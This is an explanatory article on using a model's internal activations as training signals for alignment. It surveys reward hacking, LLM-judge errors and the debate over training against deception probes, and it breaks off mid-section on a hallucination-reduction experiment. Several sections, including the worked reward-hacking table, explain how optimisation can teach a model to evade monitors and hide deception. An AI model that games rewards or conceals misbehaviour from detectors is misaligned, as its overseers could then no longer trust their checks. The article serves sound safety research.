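# Interpretability-based supervision in alignment training: using a model's internals in place of human or LLM-judge feedback

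## How alignment training is supervised, and what a model's internals could add

Interpretability-based supervision is a way of training language models that uses signals from a model's internal activations to help decide what to reinforce or change. It is part of alignment training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves, including whether it answers honestly, refuses dangerous requests and admits ignorance. An earlier and usually much larger stage teaches the model to predict text. Alignment training requires judgements about which behaviour is good, and these usually come from people or a second language model. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, offers a third source, because a network's internal state often carries information about a text, such as whether a claim in it is true, that a grader would otherwise have to provide.

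### Training on feedback

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Sample a token, append it, repeat, and the model has written an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model under training goes by the name of policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, and one complete sampled output is a rollout. A grader gives each rollout a number, the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes the core of the update in one line:

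Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the rollout, π the policy and θ its parameters. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout more likely. Ψ measures how good the rollout was, typically compared with the average. A positive Ψ makes the rollout more likely, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely. The formula doesn't contain the right answer, so training can only favour some of the things the model already writes over others.

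Most recipes subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own rollouts, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). It is zero when the policy π and the starting model π₀ agree, and large when the policy writes text that the starting model found improbable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit that reward's errors. The objective has an exact solution, which Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, take as their starting point:

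π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

With β at 0.5, an answer with a reward of 1 gains a factor of e², about 7.4, over an answer to the same prompt with a reward of 0. A wrong answer gains the same factor if the grader mistakenly gives it a reward of 1.

### People and language models as graders

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators look at two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. These preference labels are too few to grade every rollout, so developers fit a reward model to them: a network that outputs a score r for any prompt and answer, trained so that

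P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

matches the labels as closely as possible. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model then grades rollouts that no person has read.

The alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that receives written instructions, the prompt and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. Some judges use a rubric, a checklist of criteria specific to the prompt. LLM judges have spread largely because they cost less than human labelers. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while model-written data has low noise and high bias.

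Human labels may be more biased than the "low bias" half of that rule suggests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of human labels and found that annotators' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Unaided people are not always the more accurate graders, either. In checks reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people labelling without a language model's help agreed less with a human-verified reference set than language models under human guidance did, and the gap was widest on objective questions.

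*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes twelve types of bias in LLM judges, including preferences for the first answer and for longer answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy graders, compares a weak judge with a panel of frontier models. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly refused 6.8% on medical rubrics, and wrongly credited 19.8% and wrongly refused 4.4% on science rubrics. On the harder half of disputed rubric items, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from about 56% to 85%, where chance is 50%. Wrongly giving credit is the more dangerous error in training because a policy can find and repeat whatever earns it.

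### What training does with a grader's errors

Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In alignment training, the measure is the grader's score. When the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, the problem is usually called over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment, by Gao and colleagues in 2023, in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the divergence, and then declined.

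Recent runs with LLM judges show the same pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge reached its best score on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of that gain. A policy trained under a stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, though that judge also kept crediting some criteria that the reference panel rejected.

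The KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The answers grew longer, with more citations and more legalese. On a smaller set of 84 examples, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.33 between steps 15 and 45 of 476. The KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01 at that point, so a penalty on it could do little to prevent the drop.

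A flawed grader does not necessarily ruin a model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so picking the best-scoring of many samples does no systematic harm. Errors matter when they favour some behaviour that optimisation can amplify.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to find out which errors those are. Two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering improved the expected score only where the model was right more often than not. With a lenient judge, the models learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore raised the judge's threshold until it accepted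 only 35% of the untrained model's answers. In the main example, the judge had to give an answer more than a 0.98 chance of being correct to accept it. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 0.96 chance.

The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that the model answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After 120 training steps, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions absent from training, but still answered questions about present-day states. It had forgotten almost none of the capitals, since it named 94% of the refused ones correctly when the words "I don't know" were blocked. Changing only the twelve verdicts by hand could make the model refuse or answer most questions in the category. The problem didn't show up in accuracy or the overall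 abstention rate, the two metrics a developer would probably watch. Using a majority vote of five judges led to the same refusals, because the judges doubted the same answers.

By contrast, a model wrongly rewarded for a single answer memorised it for that question and carried almost nothing over to new ones. A grader's knowledge carried over just as poorly. Even training with the full answer key corrected only about one in a hundred answers on new questions. The models mostly learned to act on confidence they already had. Yue and Vance checked this by fitting a simple classifier to the untrained model's internal state, using the same 750 labelled questions, and letting it decide when the model should abstain. On two of the three question sets, it came within 0.4 points (out of 100) of the model trained with the answer key, and on the third it did better by four to six points. This is a small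 comparison on trivia, and the classifier was used only as a rule for answering, not as a training signal. But it does show that the useful information was inside the network before any grader was involved.

### Reading a network's internals

While a network processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These are its activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, often a direction in the space those numbers span, so that the concept is present to the degree that the activations point that way. A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. In its simplest form it computes

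p = σ( w · h + b )

where h is the list of activations, w a list of weights of the same length, b a constant, and p the estimated probability that the concept is present.

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentences "That movie was great" and "That movie was awful", with "okay" as the neutral case. Its probes work on distances between the members of such triples, but a simpler classifier shows how a probe is fitted. We run each sentence through the model, record the activations at the last word, label the first sentence 1 and the second 0, and adjust w and b until p is close to the labels. A probe fitted to only two sentences would be useless, because it could separate them by any difference between the last words, such as how common they are. The paper uses a large and varied set of contrasts, in which sentiment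 should be the only difference that fits all the labels.

The next step is to test the probe on sentences that weren't used to fit it. Suppose it gives three positive reviews scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three negative reviews scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive review scores higher in eight of the nine possible positive-negative pairs. That fraction, 8/9 or about 0.89, is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

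AUC depends only on order. If every score above were halved, it would stay at 0.89, although the probe would give even the clearest positive case no more than 0.45. AUC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which means that about 80% of the examples scored 0.8 should be positive, and likewise for other scores. Order may be enough for a monitor that only ranks cases for human review, but it isn't enough for a reward. In a scheme like Yue and Vance's, where "I don't know" earns 0.5, a correctness probe whose scores never reached 0.5 would teach the policy never to answer, however well the probe ranked answers. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, accordingly selects probes by AUC, then checks their calibration, then examines the scores across sample texts for oddities.

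A high AUC shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers push the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes as expected.

Probes require someone to name the concept first. Sparse autoencoders work the other way round. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, by letting features overlap in nearly perpendicular directions (superposition), so a single neuron seldom stands for a single concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites activations x as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary:

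x̂ = W_D · ReLU( W_E x + b )

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · ‖ReLU( W_E x + b )‖₁

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Fitting the autoencoder needs no labels, but it doesn't show what each entry represents. Marks and colleagues had GPT-4 write the descriptions, so the method still relies on a language model's judgement at this step. Because the dictionary changes with the autoencoder's size, they trained two sizes and had GPT-4 describe only the entries that closely matched across both.

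### Four places where internals can enter training

The most direct way to use a model's internals is to make a probe's score the whole reward or a correction to an existing one. Bhalla and colleagues write the corrected reward as r′ = r − λs, where r is the existing reward, s is the score for an unwanted concept, and λ is the strength of the correction. Prasad and colleagues estimate that their score costs about a ninetieth as much as the search-equipped model that supplied their labels. Like any other reward, the score only makes some rollouts more likely than others. No gradient passes through the probe, so the pressure on the activations is indirect.

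A developer can also add the score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises by following gradients:

L = L_task + λ · s(h)

Now the gradient passes through the probe into the activations h and gives the change to each activation that would lower the score. This direct pressure can lower the score without changing what the model writes.

Developers can use a model's internals to filter training data before training begins. A classifier applied to the internals scores tokens, passages or whole examples for a concept, and the developer drops or down-weights those where the unwanted concept accounts for the preference label. The developer then trains the model as usual.

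The remaining option controls which changes an update makes, without altering the reward or the data. Suppose annotators tended to prefer flattering answers. During training, the developer adds a "flattery" direction to the model's activations, which makes flattering text probable already, so the update does less to build the trait into the parameters. The developer removes the direction after training. Other versions delete a direction instead of adding one. Bhalla and colleagues treat reward correction, filtering and this kind of steering as one operation, "explaining away" a concept so that training no longer reinforces it. They also include a method that uses only text, a training prompt that openly asks for the trait. Their derivation assumes that the rewarded traits are statistically independent, which is a strong assumption for traits like length and helpfulness that tend to occur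 together.

In the standard implementation that Lambert describes, a reward model is a language model with one linear layer on top, which turns the final layer's activations at the last token into a single number. This is the same w · h + b calculation as before, which makes the reward model a probe on a network's last layer. Developers who train against a reward model are therefore already training against a reading of internals, and interpretability-based supervision differs from this in degree. An ordinary reward model reads a separate network, fine-tuned for the purpose, for a broad concept (which answer annotators would prefer). The probes in interpretability-based supervision read the policy itself or a frozen (unchanged) copy of the starting model, often at a middle layer, for something much narrower, such as whether a claim is false.

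Prasad and colleagues argue that a probe's small size is an advantage, because a tiny probe on features the network already has can fit a limited set of labels in few ways, whereas a large reward model can fit them in many, some of them wrong. The argument is plausible, but a small probe doesn't correct errors in the labels. Their labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a probe trained on a judge's verdicts has no obvious protection against the judge's mistakes, such as doubting correct claims about former capitals. It also matters which network the probe reads. A frozen copy of the model reads the policy's text with activations that never change, while the policy's own activations shift during training, which raises the worry that training will make the probe unreliable.

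## Arguments from theory for and against training on internals

Developers could use a probe that detects deception from a model's activations to identify which rollouts to discourage during training. After training, they could use it to check whether the model still deceives. The theoretical dispute is over whether the same probe can serve both purposes. Critics expect that training against the probe will make it useless as a check, and some doubt that such training will make the model more honest at all.

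### What outputs leave out

The case for using internals starts from a weakness in ordinary alignment training that both sides accept. Training on outputs rewards good answers, whatever internal process produced them. In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a LessWrong post, williawa (2026) argues that a capable model with bad aims would also give good answers during training, because they earn a high score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of training against detectors, makes a similar point in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He writes that a system that understands its situation can choose outputs that deceive its developers, and that nobody has a general method for giving a system a particular inner property or verifying that it has one.

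Training on internals could help because they sometimes carry information that the model's text leaves out. Yue and Vance's models had learned to refuse to name certain capitals but still encoded most of the names internally. A grader that reads only the answer "I don't know" can't distinguish ignorance from a learned refusal, but a probe might be able to.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, says that internals may show why a model acted, in a February 2026 post quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026). (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) Nanda would like to know whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it knew it was being trained or watched. For example, a model that passes up an easy chance to cheat on a programming task may have treated cheating as wrong, or it may have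 recognised the task as a test. If the answer reads the same either way, it earns the same reward. A probe that reliably detects when a model recognises a test would distinguish the two cases.

Nanda argues more broadly that every method of alignment training optimises a proxy, such as an annotator's preference or a judge's verdict, because nobody can measure alignment directly. Developers accept training on a model's behaviour, treat training on its chain of thought as dangerous, and mostly don't consider training on its internals. Nanda sees no reason in principle to accept only the first. He considers it an empirical question how well a given proxy holds up under optimisation, and he warns against "an isolated demand for rigor".

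His argument rebuts the objection that a probe is only a proxy, since every other grader is one too, and policies have learned to exploit reward models, rubrics and LLM judges. But it doesn't show that all proxies are equally safe to optimise. In a reply to Nanda quoted in the same post, Bronson Schoen says the real issue is what developers can still check if training goes wrong. After training on behaviour, they can still examine the chain of thought and the activations that produced it, but after training on the activations, they have little left to examine.

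The comparison between proxies can also be an argument against all of them. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks optimising against an output grader has the same defect as optimising against a detector. He concludes that RLHF is uniquely terrible because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

### The case against

Yudkowsky objects in *AGI Ruin* that "[o]ptimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He writes that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

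This can happen without any intention on the model's part. The detector's score can fall because the model has stopped deceiving or because the detector no longer picks up its deception. The training algorithm receives the same score in both cases, so the signal doesn't favour honesty over concealment. A commenter in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, applies the same reasoning to methods that let only selected parts of an update through. The commenter argues that unless developers can correctly interpret every part, the training pressure moves into the parts they don't understand.

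Yudkowsky uses "partially" for both outcomes and gives no proportions, so his sentence would be true of a method that produced 99 parts honesty to one part concealment, and also of a method that produced the reverse. williawa therefore accepts the sentence, and argues that the ratio differs enormously between methods.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned the objection into a rule. Developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or the technique used to analyse that method, because that technique is how they find out that a model is misbehaving. Mowshowitz was commenting on an OpenAI experiment with monitors that read the chain of thought. His account of the experiment is less absolute than his rule, because it implies that training against a detector works at first. Fooling the monitor earns the most reward, he writes,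 but it is a harder solution to find than not cheating. With a little pressure the model stops cheating, and with a lot more it learns to cheat undetected.

Training only on a model's outputs isn't fully safe either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that this training can still teach the model to write safe-looking reasoning, partly because the habit of looking safe spreads from the answer to the reasoning before it.

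Mowshowitz reads his rule broadly, counting any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model as pressure. An example from Matt MacDermott, retold in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, shows that how the findings are used can matter a great deal. Suppose 90% of the training methods a developer might try produce a misaligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer trains 100 models by different methods and throws away all that fail. Nine of the ten aligned models pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Now suppose the developer instead changes the training loss to penalize failing the test, and small changes to the parameters are enough to get around the test. Nearly every model passes, and the chance that a model is aligned stays at 10%.

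The 10% figure depends on the assumption that getting around the test is trivially easy. How easy it is to get around a probe depends on how the penalty reaches the model's parameters.

### Direct pressure and the policy gradient

Mowshowitz quotes a joke by Davidad, an AI safety researcher, in the style of the Frog and Toad children's stories. Frog puts the chain of thought in a "stop_gradient() box" and says there will be no optimisation pressure on it. The stop_gradient() instruction makes training software treat a quantity as a constant. Toad answers that there is still selection pressure. The algebra of the update rule partly supports both claims.

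Let R_θ(y) be the reward for rollout y. The subscript θ is there because a score read from the policy's live activations can change when the parameters θ change, even if the text y stays the same. Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of probability times reward:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) · R_θ(y)

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

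∇J = Σ ∇π_θ(y) · R_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) · ∇R_θ(y)

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so the next step turns both sums into averages over rollouts sampled from the policy. Since ∇π equals π · ∇ log π,

∇J = E[ R_θ(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y) ] + E[ ∇R_θ(y) ]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives this formula for any case where the parameters affect both the sampling and the quantity being averaged. The term with log π, which we call the selection term, changes how often the policy writes each text. The term with ∇R, which we call the direct term, changes the reward a given text receives.

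Now let the reward be a task reward minus a probe penalty, R_θ(y) = r(y) − λ · s(h_θ(y)). The task reward depends only on the text, so it drops out of the direct term, which becomes

E[ ∇R_θ(y) ] = − λ · E[ ∇_θ s(h_θ(y)) ]

For the simple probe s = σ(w · h + b), the derivative of the score with respect to the activations is s(1 − s) · w. The direct term therefore pushes the activations in the direction −w, whatever the text contains. If w · h + b is 3, the score is 0.95. Moving the activations along −w until the sum is −3 lowers the score to 0.05 without changing anything the network encodes in directions perpendicular to w.

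A developer applies direct pressure by adding the probe's score to the loss. williawa expects this to fail for reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward through a flaw in the task or grader instead of doing the task. Reward hacking probably involves circuits throughout the network, while the probe reads a single direction. Gradient descent can slightly rotate one representation much more easily than it can rebuild those circuits.

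Policy-gradient methods, the usual algorithms for reinforcement learning on language models, compute only the selection term. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that such estimators use only the cost's final value. This loses nothing when the reward comes from a person or a unit test, because the reward for a given text doesn't depend on θ and the direct term is zero. If the reward is computed from live activations, there is a direct term, and omitting it means the update is no longer the true gradient of the expected reward. That is an advantage here, because the missing term would train the network to write the same text with different activations. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study of training against deception probes, makes this argument in an appendix.

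In code, the difference can be very small. Schulman and colleagues show that automatic differentiation produces both terms if the programmer gives it

log π_θ(y) · R̂ + R_θ(y)

where R̂ is the recorded reward, treated as a constant. A policy-gradient program leaves out the R_θ(y) at the end. A programmer who lets the live score into the loss by mistake puts the direct term back, and Frog's box prevents this.

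A frozen copy of the starting model gives stronger protection. Its activations h₀(y) depend only on the text, so ∇_θ s(h₀(y)) is zero and omitting it doesn't change the gradient. If the probe reads live activations instead, its scores can shift over a long run as training changes the network for other reasons, and the same deceptive text may receive a lower penalty at step 1,000 than at step 1. The selection term would then favour that text, even though no gradient passed through the probe. With a frozen copy, the same text always receives the same score, so the policy can lower its penalty only by writing different text.

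This protection weakens the argument that internals show a model's reasons. Apart from numerical noise, a network's parameters and the text it has processed determine its activations. At any given point in training, a policy that writes the same answer to the same prompt therefore has the same activations each time, so the selection term can't choose a version with good reasons over one with bad reasons. It can favour good reasons only where they lead to different text, for example in the chain of thought, and the effect may not spread to other prompts. Changing the reasons behind an unchanged answer requires the direct term, which also allows evasion.

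A frozen copy restricts this further, because its activations won't show a motive that the policy acquires during training if that motive leaves no trace in the policy's text.

### What selection can still do

Toad's selection pressure remains even when the direct term is zero. The probe's score still affects which texts become more common, and the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective shows where that leads. To derive that solution for a single prompt, we write the objective as a sum over rollouts:

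Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where r is now the total reward, including any penalty, and the probabilities must add up to 1. We take the derivative with respect to each π(y), add a constant μ to enforce that condition, and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + μ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) · exp( (μ − β) / β )

The last factor is the same for every rollout and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising models' answers, gives this derivation and notes that the objective is strictly concave, so there is only one optimum. The formula is an exponential tilt, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets as a generalised Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. The latter paper also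 notes that practical algorithms only approximate the objective, so a real run may not reach this optimum.

Suppose a model can solve programming tasks honestly or by reward hacking. Honest solutions have a base probability of 0.90 and earn a reward of 0.5. Hacks earn 1, and a detector catches 99% of them. The caught hacks have a base probability of 0.099, and a penalty of 1 reduces their reward to 0. The missed hacks have a base probability of 0.001 and keep their reward of 1.

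With β at 0.1, the honest solutions have a weight of 0.90 · e⁵, or 133.6. The caught hacks have a weight of 0.099 and the missed hacks 0.001 · e¹⁰, or 22.0. Dividing 133.6 by the total gives an honest share of 85.8%. The same calculation for other values gives:

| β | Honest share without the penalty | Honest share with the penalty | Undetectable hacks without the penalty | Undetectable hacks with the penalty |
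|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 97.8% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 85.8% | 0.9% | 14.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.04% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 96.1% |

Both effects that Yudkowsky described occur at β = 0.1. The penalty reduces the overall hack rate from 94.3% of rollouts to 14.2%, but it makes undetectable hacks about fifteen times more common. The detector flags only about six rollouts in 10,000, so a developer who relied on it would think that hacking had almost disappeared, even though about one rollout in seven is a hack. At β = 0.05, the detector flags almost nothing and nearly every rollout is a hack.

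A larger penalty wouldn't help here, because the detected hacks have almost disappeared already and the penalty doesn't apply to the missed ones. The ratio of missed hacks to honest solutions is (0.001 / 0.90) · exp(0.5 / β), which doesn't depend on the penalty. Missed hacks and honest solutions are equally common when β is about 0.074. A detector that missed one hack in 1,000 instead of one in 100 would lower that value only to about 0.055.

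Two changes to the example make much more difference. The first is a higher reward for honest solutions. If they earned 0.9, perhaps because the tasks were easier, their share at β = 0.05 would be 99.2% instead of 3.9%. The second is a detector that gives graded scores. Suppose even the best-hidden hack gets a score of 0.3 and honest solutions get 0. With a penalty strength of 2, that hack's reward falls to 0.4, below the 0.5 for honest solutions, which then dominate however small β becomes.

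*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the starting model can produce at all. Under weak regularisation, therefore, a hack's initial rarity gives little protection if the hack earns more than honesty after the penalty. The experiments in *The Obfuscation Atlas* are consistent with this rule. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises them, evasion emerged, but sufficiently strong KL and detector penalties produced honest policies.

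*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the KL penalty doesn't mitigate heavy-tailed errors in the reward, where very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A probe's output is a probability between 0 and 1, which limits the size of any error. A developer who used the raw sum w · h + b as the reward would lose that limit.

williawa's main argument is about the order in which behaviours change, which also can't be inferred from the optimum. If a good probe flags 16 of 32 rollouts as reward hacking at the start of training, very few of the other 16 are hacks it missed, since the probe was accurate to begin with. Training therefore mostly reinforces rollouts in which the model really didn't hack. Reinforcement learning acts on variation that already exists, so if honesty explains 99% of the variation in the probe's score and probe failure explains 1%, honesty should increase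 much faster.

The programming example follows the sequence that Mowshowitz described. If each of the three kinds of solution has its own adjustable number (a logit), from which the model computes the probabilities, then the policy gradient for each logit without the KL penalty is π(y) · (R(y) − J), where J is the average reward. Initially, J is 0.451, and the gradient is about +0.044 for honest solutions, −0.045 for caught hacks and +0.0005 for missed hacks. The push towards honesty is therefore about 80 times as strong as the push towards evasion. Once the caught hacks are gone, J is just over 0.5, and the gradient is about −0.0006 for honest solutions and +0.0006 for missed hacks. Early stopping would help if developers could tell when to stop, but the detector's score looks good in both phases.

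A real network doesn't have a separate parameter for each kind of solution, and honest and evasive behaviour share most of their circuits. williawa also concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe, because it wouldn't have to find evasion by chance.

Repeated training may undo the protection of a large β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses training in k rounds, where each round resets the reference model to the latest policy. In theory, k rounds at β lead to the same optimum as one round at β/k. In the programming example, two rounds at 0.1 would take the honest share from 85.8% to 3.9%, although each round looks cautious alone. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* describes a similar process as natural selection, in which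 detectors remove the bad behaviours they catch, further capabilities training creates new ones, and over many generations bad behaviours evolve to escape detection. But resets may do less harm than the theory predicts. In the first paper's experiments, the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a correspondingly lower β, which the theory doesn't explain.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sees a dilemma in using a fixed judge for alignment training when the model keeps learning after deployment. If the optimisation is strong, he argues, the model will learn to exploit the judge. If it is weak, the model will eventually drift so far from good behaviour that slight corrections can't bring it back. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which reproduces his comment, suggests that drift and regular correction could instead settle into a stable cycle, especially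 with several different judges.

### Beliefs, desires and human compassion

Byrnes nevertheless defends one form of training on internals. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. The exception would be if interpretability were good enough to detect any problematic thought, which Byrnes considers unlikely. But he thinks human brains already use a version that avoids the obvious failure.

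Byrnes gives compassion as an example of reinforcement learning on internals. People feel bad when they see a friend suffer, and also when they believe that a friend far away is suffering. They can't see or hear the distant friend, so the brain's innate reward system must be responding to something inside their learned model of the world. If training on internals always destroyed the signal, compassion for absent friends should fade as people learn not to trigger it, but it generally doesn't.

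Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. A person can expect something without wanting it, or the reverse. He holds that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places, and that it updates beliefs when predictions turn out wrong and desires in response to reward. In his simplified model, a desire is a linear function that scores how good a thought or plan from the belief system is, which is the same kind of calculation a probe performs.

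The innate reward system reads the beliefs, and its reward changes the desires but doesn't directly change the beliefs. As Byrnes puts it, "The loop doesn't close." Suppose I believe that a friend is ill, and the belief is painful. The pain may make me want to help, but it can't directly change the belief, which changes only when I get evidence about my friend's health.

His design removes the gradient formula's direct term by construction, and it also keeps reward from incidentally changing the representations that the detector reads. Selection can still occur, as Byrnes acknowledged in a correction dated 13 February 2026. He imagines a deception probe connected to the reward, and a belief system that already contains two plans, one to deceive in a way that sets off the probe and one to deceive in a way that doesn't. The reward wouldn't create the evasive plan or make the belief system more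 likely to develop it, but would reinforce it if the system happened to try it. A partly evasive plan might earn a partial reward, and training could then improve it step by step. The evasive plan is like the missed hacks in the programming example, which started at one in 1,000.

A commenter suggested that the brain's technique might simply be very robust, but Byrnes doesn't think it is. He conjectures that many autistic adults find the innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming and learn, from early childhood, ways of relating to people that avoid triggering it. In his account, they still understand when someone is angry with them, but that belief has little or no link to the innate reaction. This reading of autism is speculative, but the possibility that an accurate belief can lose this link is a real problem for the commenter's suggestion. An accurate internal model of deception would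 likewise be useful to an AI for many purposes, but that wouldn't guarantee that a probe could still read it.

Applying the idea to language models is difficult because they have no known division between beliefs and desires. The same parameters predict text, store knowledge and determine which answer the model prefers, and a reward update can change any of them. One commenter on Byrnes's post proposed using gradient routing, which restricts an update to chosen parameters, so that rewards from a probe would change only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter added that such parameters may not exist, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable.

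In a comment on his own post, williawa ranks the available designs by how much they reduce misbehaviour relative to how much they damage interpretability. Letting gradients pass through the probe is the worst. Using the probe's score as a reward is better, reading a frozen copy is better still, and Byrnes's separation would be best. The frozen copy imitates part of that separation, since reward can't change the network that the probe reads. But a frozen network also stops learning, so its activations show how the starting model would read a text. In Byrnes's design, the belief system would keep learning about the world and guiding the AI's actions, so a detector could keep reading the reasons behind them. williawa expects this to be quite hard to build with any method that follows the usual sequence of pretraining, instruction tuning and further training.

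## A demonstration: probes as the reward for reducing hallucinations

Hallucinations are a convenient way to test training on internals, because a web search can show afterwards whether the model became more truthful or only scored better on the probe. Prasad and colleagues used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to repair false claims in its own long answers. They call the method RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards) and report a 58% fall in hallucinations when the trained model runs with a monitor that interrupts it whenever a probe flags a claim. Without the monitor, the trained model hallucinates about 10% less than the original.

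### From a false claim to a reward

The prompts come from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. The researchers added an instruction encouraging detailed answers, which give a model more chances to be wrong. Gemma wrote four answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, then listed every checkable claim, such as a name, date, number or citation, and searched the web for evidence. It checked each claim twice, and the researchers kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of about five million claims, Gemini found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and the other 12% remained undecided. Unsupported claims count as hallucinations in this study, and the average answer had about 15 of them among 65 claims.

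Next, before any training, the researchers showed Gemma its unsupported claims, told it that a "student" had written them and a grader had flagged them, and let it maintain, retract or correct each one. Gemma maintained 39%, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini, again with web search, graded the corrections and retractions. Gemma was much better at retracting claims than at correcting them. Retractions succeeded 69% of the time, but only 15% of the corrections fixed the claim, and 73% missed the error.

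The researchers used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations. A localization probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and a classification probe estimates the chance that the claim is a hallucination. A correction probe estimates the chance that correcting the claim would succeed, and a retraction probe does the same for retracting it. All four are more complex than the single weighted sum w · h + b. The localization probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the other three use attention to give some tokens more weight than others.

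In each training step, the policy writes 512 answers. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads them, and the localization and classification probes flag claims with at least a 0.7 chance of being hallucinations. The policy then receives 1,024 of the flagged claims and writes 32 repairs for each, in a separate context from the answer. The frozen copy reads the 32,768 repairs, and the correction or retraction probe scores them.

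A probe fitted to recognise successful corrections might still give a high score to text that is garbled or useless in some other way. The reward therefore multiplies three numbers:

reward = legibility × substantiveness × probe score

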